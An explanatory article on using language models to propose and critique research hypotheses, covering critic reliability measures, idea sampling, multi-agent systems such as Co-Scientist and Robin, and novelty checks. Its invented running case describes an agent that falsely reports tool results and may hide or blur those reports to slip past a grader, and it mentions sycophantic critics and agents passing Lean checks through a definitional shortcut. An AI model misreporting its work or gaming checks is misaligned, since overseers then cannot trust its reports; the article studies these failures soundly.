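# Using language models to generate and critique research hypotheses and attack scenarios

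## What the procedure is and how its reliability is measured

Researchers use large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to propose hypotheses, to list ways a system or argument could fail, and to find errors in the resulting work. Both the generation and the criticism of ideas by such methods have precedents older than the models. Programs that search for scientific explanations go back to the 1960s, and King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot system his group built in the 2000s, as the first machine to make discoveries by running its own loop of hypothesis and experiment. Adam represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and adjusted the probability of each hypothesis. Security engineers have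 long practised red-teaming, in which they deliberately try to make a system, plan or argument fail in order to find its weaknesses.

A language model can generate or critique hypotheses and attack scenarios from a written request, in almost any field, within seconds. Unlike Adam, which could produce only statements its logic allowed, a language model can produce any statement, including nonsense that reads well, so most of the difficulty is in working out which of its output to believe.

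### The research cycle

The procedure has six steps: generate, select, attack, criticise, revise and report. The researcher first asks a model for candidates, which may be explanations of an observation or attack scenarios, meaning concrete accounts of how an adversary, an accident or a flaw could defeat a system or a claim. Someone then selects which candidates to pursue, because a model can write fifty in a few minutes and a small team can test only a handful. Attacking the chosen idea means looking for conditions under which it fails, and above all for a rival hypothesis, another explanation that would account for the same observation. Next, a critic, which here always means a model assigned to find errors, reviews the design, the code or the draft. The researcher then revises and reports, and the report usually starts the next round.

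In the criticising and revising steps, it matters where the criticism gets its information. Self-critique is when a model criticises its own output without new outside information. External feedback is information the model did not produce itself, such as a test result, a retrieved document or a measurement.

Errors can enter at every handover. King's examples include a fluent but scientifically incoherent hypothesis, a simulation of the wrong model, and a mathematically correct statistical analysis that answers the wrong question. None of these errors is obvious from the text that the next step receives.

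An agent is a language model that plans and carries out a series of steps with tools such as code and search, and it can run the whole cycle without a person stepping in. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a topic or a field, a folder of papers and some software, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers and 8 experimental programmes. Checking it all would take one person about 160 working days, assuming three days per item. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and they judge most of the output to be solid work of ordinary importance, but they caution that this does not establish how much of the unreviewed material is sound.

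### A running case

This example and its numbers are invented. A team trains an agent that runs code and searches documents for its users. The agent sometimes falsely reports a tool result. For instance, it writes that the tests passed when the log shows that the test run crashed. The team adds training examples in which the agent states plainly that a tool failed. The share of trials with a false report then falls from 20% (24 of 120) to 10% (12 of 120). The team's favoured hypothesis is that the new examples made the agent more honest about its tools.

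A two-sided z-test for two proportions gives the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the change had no effect. The rate across both groups is 36 in 240, or 15%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.15 × 0.85 × 2/120), or about 0.046. The observed difference of 0.10 is 2.17 standard errors, which gives p ≈ 0.03. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1 to 19 percentage points.

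That is decent evidence that the count didn't fall purely by chance, but it doesn't show why the count fell. An agent that had just stopped mentioning tool results in half of its answers could produce the same two numbers.

### Plausible text and true text

A language model can explain the drop from 24 to 12 in a few seconds, and the explanation will read well whether or not it is right. To check it, someone has to read 240 logs. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, distinguishes generation, which produces plausibility, from verification, which has to check reliability. The checker must identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover assumptions that the author never wrote down, and test whether the evidence supports the claim. Every new reader who wants to be sure has to repeat this work. Ma also notes that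 a plausible paper used to take months of skilled work, which kept out some careless papers. That filter has weakened, while checking has not become easier to the same degree.

The difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it depends on the subject. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. A new diet ("eat only bison and broccoli") can be proposed in one line but takes years to test on a population, and many scientific hypotheses are similarly easier to propose than to test.

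Even for code and formal proofs, which have checkable answers, the checks are limited. Passing a set of tests shows only that a program works on those tests. Lean, a proof assistant, checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic, so the conclusion of a proof it accepts follows from the assumptions. But, as Gusev and Bernal Neira explain, Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the claim the researcher meant. They cite a statement from kinetic theory that Lean accepted but that was true only because the class of objects it covered contained nothing but the zero function. A human reader caught the problem. They also cite a group of agents for which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

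Novelty, importance and completeness have no such checker. A result is called new when nobody has found it in the literature they could reach, and importance depends on what a field cares about. Ma counts both novelty and importance as partly social judgments. Completeness is a problem for anyone who lists hazards, because a reader can judge the items on the list but can't see what is missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) deals with the same asymmetry in answer keys, grading rubrics and test suites that models write. A model judges a given item more easily than it lists everything that belongs, and every check that relies on the list has the same omissions.

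Much machine-learning engineering assumes that checking an answer is easier than writing one. Engineers have a model write many answers and keep the one that a checker rates highest, which makes sense only if the checker is better than the writer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this assumption through the work on self-improving models and notes exceptions in which models generate better than they verify. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a roadmap and user guide, reports the same pattern as these exceptions for research as a whole, where systems produce research-like artefacts more reliably than they establish whether those artefacts are sound. This finding conflicts with the engineering assumption less than it seems to, because checking is easy when the checker has a short answer and a fixed criterion. A research claim usually comes with neither, so somebody must first write the tests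 or the answer key.

### The measures

Recall is the share of the real errors or hazards that a procedure finds, so a critic that catches 7 of 10 mistakes in a report has a recall of 70%. To know how many errors there are to find, researchers insert known mistakes, called planted errors, into an otherwise ordinary document. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single system caught 71. Without a count of false alarms, this figure can't distinguish a careful reader from one who objects to every paragraph.

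Precision is the share of a critic's flags that point to a real error. If a critic raises 20 flags and 7 of them point to real errors, its precision is 35%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that the critic flags. A critic that flags 10 of 50 sound reports has a false-positive rate of 20%.

Precision changes with how common errors are, even when the critic stays the same. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that screened 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a rule. It caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 of the other 917, so 63 of its 196 flags were correct, a precision of 32%. If half of the responses had broken the rule, the same detection and false-flag rates would have given a precision of about 84%. Precision measured on a collection with many errors therefore overstates the precision to expect on a collection with few.

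Published "false-positive rates" also measure different things. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses the term for the share of flags, on papers without planted errors, that a panel judged clearly false. One system's rate of 2.8% on astrophysics papers is about 3 false flags out of 106, and between one and three of the 15 papers (7% to 20%) received them. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term for the share of unsound research proposals that a model approves, because they count approval as positive.

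The remaining two terms describe judgments influenced by something other than the work being judged. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user appears to believe or want. For example, a sycophantic critic calls the drop from 24 to 12 convincing when told that the team hopes the training change works, but weak when told that the team has doubts. Confirmation bias is seeking, producing or weighting evidence in favour of a belief already held. A researcher shows this bias by rereading the 12 remaining false reports for reasons to reclassify them, but never rereading the 108 trials that counted as honest.

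### When a critic's verdict carries information

A verdict is evidence only if the critic gives different verdicts on sound and unsound ideas. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. For an approval, it is the probability that the critic approves a sound idea divided by the probability that it approves an unsound one. Multiplying the prior odds that an idea is sound by this ratio gives the odds after the approval.

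Suppose a critic approves 90% of sound ideas and 80% of unsound ones, and 30% of candidate ideas in the field are sound. Of 1,000 ideas, it approves 270 of the 300 sound ones and 560 of the 700 unsound ones. Of the 830 ideas it approves, 270 are sound, so an approval raises the probability that an idea is sound only from 30% to about 33%. Multiplying the prior odds, 30/70 = 0.43, by the likelihood ratio, 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, gives the same result, since odds of 0.48 are a probability of about 33%. A rejection is more informative because it lowers the probability from 30% to about 18%, but the critic rejects only 17 ideas in 100.

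Real language-model critics have come close to this. Ho and colleagues took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether each design was sound. They compared the answers with the soundness scores given by the conference's own reviewers. They used two prompts, a plain request for an assessment and a stricter instruction to answer "low soundness" unless both the idea and the design were clearly strong. The likelihood ratios and updated probabilities below are calculated from the models' approval rates and a prior of 30%.

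| Critic | Approves sound | Approves unsound | Likelihood ratio of approval | After approval | After rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 33% | 18% |
| Mean of 12 models, standard prompt | 91.8% | 74.0% | 1.24 | 35% | 12% |
| Mean of 12 models, strict prompt | 36.2% | 19.9% | 1.82 | 44% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 74.6% | 35.4% | 2.11 | 47% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 0% | 0% | none | no approvals | 30% |
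| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 66.4% | 27.8% | 2.39 | 51% | 17% |

The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the design alone. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the rates may not hold for later models.

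Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejects every design, so it catches all the flawed ones, but its rejection is no evidence that a design is flawed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which a model marks every answer correct and so gives a score of 100% whatever the true accuracy. The same fault can go unnoticed in written reviews. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) describes AI reviews that match some of the official reviewers' concerns only because they list so many complaints.

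Collot and colleagues recommend summarizing such cases with Youden's J, which here is the approval rate on sound work minus the approval rate on unsound work. Guessing gives a J of zero. The 12 models averaged 17.8 points under the standard prompt and 16.3 under the strict one, so the strict prompt made them approve less without making them better, on average, at telling sound work from unsound. Individual models varied a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6's J rose under the strict prompt, while GPT-5.4's fell to zero.

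A critic's likelihood ratio depends on the kind of flaw and the subject. When Ho and colleagues inserted gross mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of 77. The ratio was about 2 for naturally occurring flaws. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade another model's exam answers. Its J was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology, where the confidence interval included zero.

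Adding critics helps less than multiplying the odds for each approval suggests, because critics' errors can overlap. Nine independent approvals, each multiplying the odds by 1.125, would raise a probability of 30% to 55%. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was equivalent to about two independent votes, which would raise 30% only to 35%.

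The team in the invented case can test its critic before relying on the critic's judgment of the training change. The test needs write-ups of earlier experiments that the team knows to be sound, and others with the kind of flaw it is worried about, such as comparing hard trials before a change with easy trials after it. The flaws should be subtle, because GPT-5.4 easily caught the gross ones. The test also needs many write-ups of each kind. If the critic approves 18 of 20 sound write-ups and 16 of 20 flawed ones, the gap in approval rates is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points. With 200 of each, at the same approval rates, the margin is about 7 points.

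## Generating research hypotheses

So far, the team in the invented case has only one hypothesis for a critic to judge, which is that the new training examples made the agent more honest. The simplest way to get more is to describe the observation to a model, ask for an explanation, and send the same request many times. The other common procedures also show the model its own earlier ideas, published papers, the data, or comments from other models before it answers.

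### Repeated sampling

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. To collect hypotheses, a researcher can send the request N times in separate conversations, which are independent and can run at the same time. Merging answers that express the same idea in different words often leaves far fewer than N distinct hypotheses.

Suppose the model draws each answer at random from K equally likely ideas. The chance that one answer misses a particular idea is 1 − 1/K, and the chance that all N answers miss it is (1 − 1/K)^N. The expected number of distinct ideas is K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^N). With 200 possible ideas, 100 answers give about 79 distinct ideas and 400 answers give about 173. Four times as many answers yield little more than twice as many ideas, and after 400 answers the next one has a 13% chance of being new.

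Real models produce some ideas more often than others, which makes repetition worse. If 10 of the 200 ideas had half of the probability and the other 190 shared the rest evenly, 100 answers would give about 54 distinct ideas and 400 would give about 134. Nearly all the missing ideas would be ones the model rarely writes, which may be the ones a researcher most wants.

A team can use the Good–Turing estimate to approximate the chance that the model's next answer will contain a new idea. The estimate is the number of ideas that have come up exactly once, divided by the number of answers so far. If 30 ideas came up once in 100 answers, the next answer has roughly a 30% chance of containing a new one. The estimate doesn't account for explanations the model would never write in response to that request.

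### Showing the model its earlier ideas

In sequential prompting, each request includes the ideas so far and an instruction to produce a different one. If the model always followed that instruction, 100 calls on the pool of 200 would give 100 distinct ideas instead of 79. However, the calls must run one after another, and the early ideas may influence the later ones.

The gain depends on how many calls the team makes and how strongly the model favours certain ideas. Fifty independent calls on the even pool already give about 44 distinct ideas, so the list could add at most 6, even if the model obeyed it perfectly. On the uneven pool, 50 independent calls give about 33, so the list could add up to 17.

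Language models can repeat ideas even when told not to. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. Each request included ten related papers and the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction to avoid repeating them. A second program turned each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted the idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch until the total number of distinct ideas levelled off.

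That is roughly what 4,000 draws from a pool of 200 would produce. But the figure comes from a mid-2024 model, and a different similarity cut-off would have given a different count. Because every request included the list of titles, the experiment doesn't show whether independent calls would have repeated themselves more. A team can test this on its own question by making the same number of calls with and without the list, then having someone merge the duplicates without knowing which method produced each idea.

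### Starting from published papers

Researchers used literature to generate hypotheses before language models existed. King traces the practice to Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected papers on fish oil and blood viscosity with papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder that no publication had linked to fish oil. The current version of the method retrieves papers with a search engine, puts their titles and abstracts in the prompt, and asks the model to identify a gap in the research and propose a study to fill it.

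Some systems look for gaps in the research before they call the model. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) describes a program that extracts short statements from AI papers, such as "method A was evaluated on dataset B", and merges different names for the same thing. The program then searches the combined statements using fixed rules. If two methods for a task have results on a dataset and a third method has none, it reports a gap. It sends these gaps to the model in four parallel calls with identical wording and merges the answers. Such a gap may mean that nobody has tried the comparison, that somebody tried it and never published, or that the result appears after the first 12,000 characters of a paper, which is all the program reads.

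Models that read the same papers as human researchers still propose a narrower range of studies. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared models' ideas with those in 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, a model-assisted procedure identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those works and each proposed an idea. GPT-5.4-mini labelled every idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the method it used, and its labels agreed well with those of two of the study's researchers on a sample of 150 papers.

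Only 12.1% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas from the nine models, depending on the model. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas. In a closer look at two of the models, Chen and colleagues found that 9.1% of human ideas replaced a specific component of an existing approach, compared with 0.9% of those models' ideas.

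Neither extended reasoning nor summaries of the full papers widened the range of the models' ideas. Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, raised the share of connecting ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these two models the summaries instead of abstracts also moved their ideas further from the human distribution. Adding a second model may add less variety than a researcher would hope, because the two models' ideas for the same paper resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea.

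The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human ideas had survived months of work and peer review, while the models answered once. The earlier works were chosen with hindsight from the finished human paper. The prompt also told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which invites ideas that connect them, although other wordings gave similar results. The study doesn't show that ideas of this kind are worse, and Swanson's was one. A researcher who prompts a model with a stack of abstracts can still expect about half of the answers to propose joining two things. Giving each call a different task, such as finding a doubtful assumption or a measurement that nobody has made, may help, but this is a guess.

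### Starting from data

A model can also look for hypotheses in a dataset. King describes BACON, an early program that rediscovered known scientific laws by searching tables of numbers for constant ratios and products. Current agents query tables with code, so they can search tables far too large to fit in a prompt.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) measured how much such an agent misses by planting 351 relationships in 15 artificial datasets, each with 53 to 65 variables and at least a million rows. A relationship could be that customers whose last purchase was more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave. The agent received the table and the name of the outcome, but no question to guide it. The researchers had built the simulation that generated the data, so they could test any claim the agent made by changing the relevant variable there and measuring the effect.

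Their agent, HypAgent, works in rounds:

1. A model suggests variables that might matter.
2. A program calculates what share of the variation in the outcome each variable explains in a sample, and keeps the best.
3. The agent queries the full table to find out where the effect starts, which subgroups show it, and whether another variable accounts for it.
4. The program subtracts what the accepted hypothesis explains from the outcome, and the next round searches what is left.

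The subtraction apparently discourages repetition more than a list of earlier ideas does. The model that suggests variables is also given the hypotheses accepted so far, but when the researchers removed the subtraction, duplicates rose by 68.8% and recall fell by 12 percentage points.

HypAgent found 51% of the planted relationships, and 47% of its distinct claims were correct. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running on the same model, found 39%, and 31% of its distinct claims were correct. HypAgent missed 172 relationships. It never identified the relevant variable in 53 of these. In the other 119, it found a relevant variable but described the wrong kind of relationship (87) or got the size of the effect wrong (32).

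These figures might not carry over to real data. A claim counted as wrong if its effect size was off by more than 10%, which is stricter than many researchers would need. On the other hand, Claude Opus 4.8 had suggested the planted relationships, and a related model may find those easier to guess than the causes of a real outcome. The type of error is still a useful warning. In the invented case, an agent might report that false reports become more common as logs get longer, when in fact the software cuts off logs above a certain length and so removes the crash message at the end. The agent would have picked the right variable, but a team acting on its hypothesis would shorten all the logs when it only needed to stop cutting them off.

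### Systems of several agents

Multi-agent systems divide the work among several copies of a model, or several different models, each with its own instructions. The best-known example for generating hypotheses is Google's Co-Scientist. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) announced it as a system built on Gemini 2.0. Nature published the peer-reviewed account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2026), in May 2026.

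A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal, which six specialised agents then work on, according to NeuronFeed's summary, *Google DeepMind launches Co-Scientist multi-agent AI system for research*. A generation agent proposes hypotheses, a proximity agent maps the relationships between them, and a reflection agent criticises them. A ranking agent runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated scientific debates. An evolution agent revises the highest-ranked hypotheses, and a meta-review agent combines the findings of the reviews. The revised hypotheses can then enter further rounds.

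With pairwise comparison, the model doesn't have to score each hypothesis on an absolute scale. But winning a match shows only that a model ranked one hypothesis above another, so a tournament produces a winner even if every hypothesis in it rests on the same false premise.

Google and its collaborators tested some of the output in laboratories. In one project, Co-Scientist proposed new uses for approved drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026) explains that expert oncologists reviewed the proposals and selected some to test on cells. The oncologists therefore share credit with the system for the success. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* reports that the candidates killed leukaemia cells selectively at concentrations a patient could receive. It also lists two other tests. Drug targets that Co-Scientist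 proposed for liver fibrosis, or scarring, reduced signs of the disease in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown in a laboratory. The system also proposed a mechanism by which bacteria pass on genes, which researchers at Imperial College had already discovered but not yet published.

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses the results of the experiments it proposes. It looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Literature-search agents proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear debris, and selected drugs that might do this. People carried out the experiments, an analysis agent called Finch interpreted the measurements, and Robin used the findings to propose the next round.

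Robin's main candidate was ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use that blocks the enzyme ROCK. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* notes that the drug worked in cell experiments and that Robin later found a second candidate, KL001. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which pointed to the gene ABCA1 as a possible part of the mechanism. Human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions, according to the trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International. Candidates like these would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to a Nature Asia press release (2026).

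Whether the results are new is more contentious. The gene-transfer mechanism had not been published, but the Imperial researchers already knew it, so the result is best read as a test with a known answer. It is a good test only if the answer was hard to infer from earlier papers. An unpublished conclusion can follow from published findings, as Swanson's did. Combining those findings is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than producing an idea that does not follow from earlier papers. The leukaemia drugs were also already known, and only their proposed use was new.

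Critics of Robin said on Twitter that its hypothesis was "obvious in retrospect". The FutureHouse team answers in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that, to its knowledge, nobody else had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration, and that the idea would have been very hard to reach without the agents. The team also concedes that the finding is not the kind of bold leap that the program AlphaGo made with move 37 against a Go champion.

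Neither side's argument does much to settle the dispute. Many good hypotheses look obvious once someone has stated them, and a claim to be first is only as reliable as the search for earlier work. A better test would be to ask eye specialists who had not heard of the result to list candidate drugs for the disease, and count how often they named a ROCK inhibitor. Checking for earlier failed attempts is even harder. Clinical Laboratory International reports that both research groups want better access to negative and unpublished results. Without that access, a system can propose an experiment that has already failed in another laboratory.

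The laboratory results also don't show whether the debates and revisions improved the hypotheses. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2026) tested the related idea that a system should first speculate freely and then filter. One model generated hypotheses with high randomness, another criticised them with the help of web search, and a third condensed the criticism. After eight rounds, an evaluator extracted the final hypotheses. The experiment compared the full system with a direct answer, a model that revised its own answer, and three versions of the system that each lacked one component.

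Direct answers did worst on most measures. But the full system was not better overall than having a model revise its own work, and self-revision produced the highest rate of hypotheses that counted as both valid and highly novel. The evidence is weak because the 180 runs covered only two problems, desalination and parliamentary deadlock, and a model judged how feasible the hypotheses were. The novelty score also compared their vocabulary with that of simpler methods, so unusual wording could pass for an unusual idea. Reading individual outputs, Rodríguez Álvarez found that web search and outside criticism tended to change which mechanism survived, while self-revision mostly improved the existing one. A researcher could reasonably start with a single revision and add a search step where physical or legal limits might rule an idea out.

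### Asking for rival hypotheses

All of these procedures can produce a long list of explanations that fit the available evidence equally well. To make progress, the team needs explanations that predict different things. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a good set of hypotheses as one that is grounded in the facts, testable, and made up of claims that an investigation could tell apart. The researchers removed the conclusions from 988 cases, drawn from research papers, accident investigations and similar documents, and asked 15 models what might explain the remaining facts.

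A judging model then compared the answers in pairs, with no indication that some were hypotheses drawn from the original expert documents. The experts' set ranked fourth, behind the sets from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. This shows that current models can write hypotheses that another model rates as well grounded and useful, but nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true.

In the invented case, the team can ask for separating observations directly:

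> An agent falsely reported a tool result 24 times in 120 trials before a training change and 12 times in 120 trials afterwards. One explanation is that the change made the agent more honest about its tools. Give other explanations that would produce the same counts if this one were false. For each, name an observation for which it and the honesty explanation predict different results, state both predictions, and say whether existing logs could show the difference. List separately any explanation for which you can find no such observation.

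The request does not reveal which explanation the team prefers, so a sycophantic model is less likely to favor it. Explanations that nobody can yet test go in a separate list because they may still be true. The team can send the request 20 times and merge the answers. If most of the answers give the agent as the cause, the team can ask specifically about the trials or the grading.

Four of the rival hypotheses might look like this. The figures are based on the assumptions that every answer before the change stated a tool result and that tools failed in 60 of the first 120 trials.

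| Rival hypothesis | Observation that would separate it | If the agent became more honest | If the rival is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mentions tool results half as often | False reports among answers that state a result | Falls from 24 of 120 (20%) to 12 of 120 (10%) | Stays at 20%, with 12 of 60 |
| Tools failed half as often in the second batch | False reports among trials in which a tool failed | Falls from 24 of 60 (40%) to 12 of 60 (20%) | Stays at 40%, with 12 of 30 |
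| The agent words its false reports more vaguely and the grader misses them | A second grading against the logs by someone who does not know which batch an answer came from | Still finds about 24 and 12 | Finds about 24 in both batches |
| The agent learned to admit only the kinds of failure in the new examples | False reports after other kinds of tool failure | Falls as well | Stays about the same |

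The team can make the first three observations using only the logs and answers it already has. For the fourth, it needs to run new trials unless the existing ones include enough failures of other kinds.

A model can also propose an observation that doesn't distinguish between two explanations. Suppose the agent has gone silent only in cases where it would otherwise have made a false report. The share of false reports among the answers that state a result would then fall from 24 of 120 to 12 of 108, or about 11%, almost as if the agent had become more honest. The first row of the table would not be enough to detect this. A better observation is how often the agent says plainly that a tool failed when it did, because that rate should rise if the agent has become more honest but stay the same if it has only gone silent.

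The result could also fall between the two predictions. If 90 answers in the second batch state a tool result and 12 of them are false, the rate is 13%. That is lower than the original 20%, but the same z-test now gives p ≈ 0.20, so the team can no longer rule out that the agent is as unreliable as before when it mentions its tools. The team would need more trials to decide, and it would have to weigh them against the trials needed to test the fourth rival.

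## Choosing which hypotheses to pursue

The team in the invented case now has a favoured hypothesis and four rivals, and a model could add dozens more. Before anyone spends weeks on one of them, it helps to ask separately whether someone has already tested it, whether it looks promising, and whether it works in practice. These questions can have different answers, since a new idea may be hopeless and a promising one may already have been tested. Only an experiment can show whether an idea works, but people often assume it does because it is new or looks promising.

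The team wants to know why its false reports fell, and an explanation that another group has already published would be enough. Novelty becomes important if the team also wants to publish the favoured hypothesis or build a long project on it.

### Asking a model whether a question is new

The obvious way to check whether a research question is new is to ask a model with a search tool whether anyone has studied it. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found that current models usually get this right when they must answer yes or no, but obscure the answer in an ordinary reply. The test used 40 questions from highly rated papers accepted at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models' training, and the searches covered only work from before the submission deadline. As far as the reviewers knew, nobody had studied any of the 40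 questions before these papers.

Each of six systems received every question twice, in separate sessions. The first was an ordinary request from a user who was about to start a project and asked whether the question had already been studied. The second request supplied the papers the system had found the first time and required a yes or no, with a probability. Two models sorted the answers to the first request into "studied", "open" and "hedged", without knowing which system had written them. An answer counted as hedged if, for example, it called the question open but said that earlier work had answered most of it.

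| System | Separate judgment: not studied | Ordinary answer: plainly open | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

One research question was whether a model can predict from a handful of someone's past decisions what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer about whether this had already been studied began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." In a separate judgment, it answered no and gave a 30% probability that the question had been studied.

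A model that answered "no" to everything would score 100% on these 40 questions, so the separate judgments in the table prove little by themselves. Zyskind also tested questions that published papers do answer, mixed with altered versions that no paper seems to answer. With the two kinds weighted equally, the yes-or-no judgments were right 89% to 99% of the time. When the answering paper was available, 88% to 100% of the ordinary answers also plainly reported that somebody had done the work, so the vagueness is mostly confined to open questions.

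Part of the trouble is that the models exaggerate what earlier papers cover. Zyskind split each question into core parts: task or setting, method, outcome and study design. A "near match" was a claim that a paper answered the question or differed in only one part. On the 40 COLM questions, the models made 43 such claims, and 34 were wrong. When the same models later checked those papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of the 34. GPT-6 Astra decided which claims were wrong, which is a weakness because it was also one of the systems tested. With Astra's own answers left out, the other systems still rejected 25 of 28.

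The paper closest to the question has the most influence. In another experiment, the models received an altered question and four papers, one of which had answered the original version. Replacing that paper with another on the same general topic cut hedged answers from 61% to 33% across the six systems, and from 70% to 18% for Astra. The yes-or-no judgments barely changed. Hedging changed much less in Anthropic's models, perhaps because they could recall most of the papers that Zyskind had removed. A lot of good research begins one step beyond a known paper, and a researcher with such a question can therefore expect an especially discouraging answer.

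More capable models may not close the gap between a model's judgment and its answer. Among 22 models that read the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but also had larger gaps (the correlation between capability and gap size was 0.81).

Zyskind's correction replaces the ordinary answer with one built from a template. The template gives the model's yes-or-no judgment first, then what the closest paper leaves unanswered according to the model's own check of it, then the other papers as related work. With this correction, Astra's share of plainly open answers rose from 8% to 95%. A template that prints the judgment will naturally agree with it and repeat its mistakes, so the increase is less impressive than it looks. The more useful finding is that asking the model to begin with its judgment was not enough. When all six systems read the same papers, that instruction raised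 the share only from 52% to 63%, compared with 92% for the template, because the descriptions of earlier papers that came after the judgment still made the question sound partly answered.

Rewording the request takes less work. Zyskind tried "Which published studies have addressed the following research question, and what did they find?" on 30 other open questions. The share of answers that plainly called the question open rose from 3% to 80% for Astra and from 47% to 90% for Sonnet. Asking "Is this research question novel?" gave the largest gaps of the five wordings tested.

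Nobody has shown that hedged answers make researchers abandon good projects. The readers in Zyskind's experiment were models, and they recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers. After an answer that failed to call the question open, 84% of them advised explaining what the project adds to earlier work, compared with 23% after an answer that plainly called it open. That advice is sensible for almost any project. The correction also didn't consistently change how often the readers gave it. The rate barely changed for one pair of reader models (52% before, 49% after) but fell from 70% to 39% for another.

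### Copied ideas that pass as new

A model can also call a question open because its search missed the paper that answers it. Zyskind tested this by withholding the answering paper. Where the model also could not name that paper from memory, Astra recognised only 3 of 14 questions as already studied, and Sonnet 3 of 12.

Searching for earlier work matters most for ideas that a model wrote, because they can closely match published work under different names. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Thirty-six were new proposals made with the program that Si and colleagues used for their 2024 study. The other 14 were examples that earlier research teams had published to demonstrate their systems. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely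 original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step), with 4 for a method largely assembled from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the source papers' authors whether they agreed.

Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) scored 4 or 5 with the source authors' agreement. The number rises to 18 (36%) when cases in which those authors could not be reached are included. One proposal measured a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which an earlier paper had described as a weighted adjacency matrix. The rest of the method also matched, and the earlier paper's authors confirmed the overlap. Expert reviewers in the 2024 study had read this proposal without noticing the overlap.

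The experts knew what they were supposed to find, which could have inflated some scores, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. But experts with limited time will also miss some sources, which could have lowered others. The comparison can't establish "plagiarism", since a model might arrive at a known method without reproducing a particular paper. Whether the model copied the method or arrived at it independently makes no difference to someone deciding whether to spend three months on the idea.

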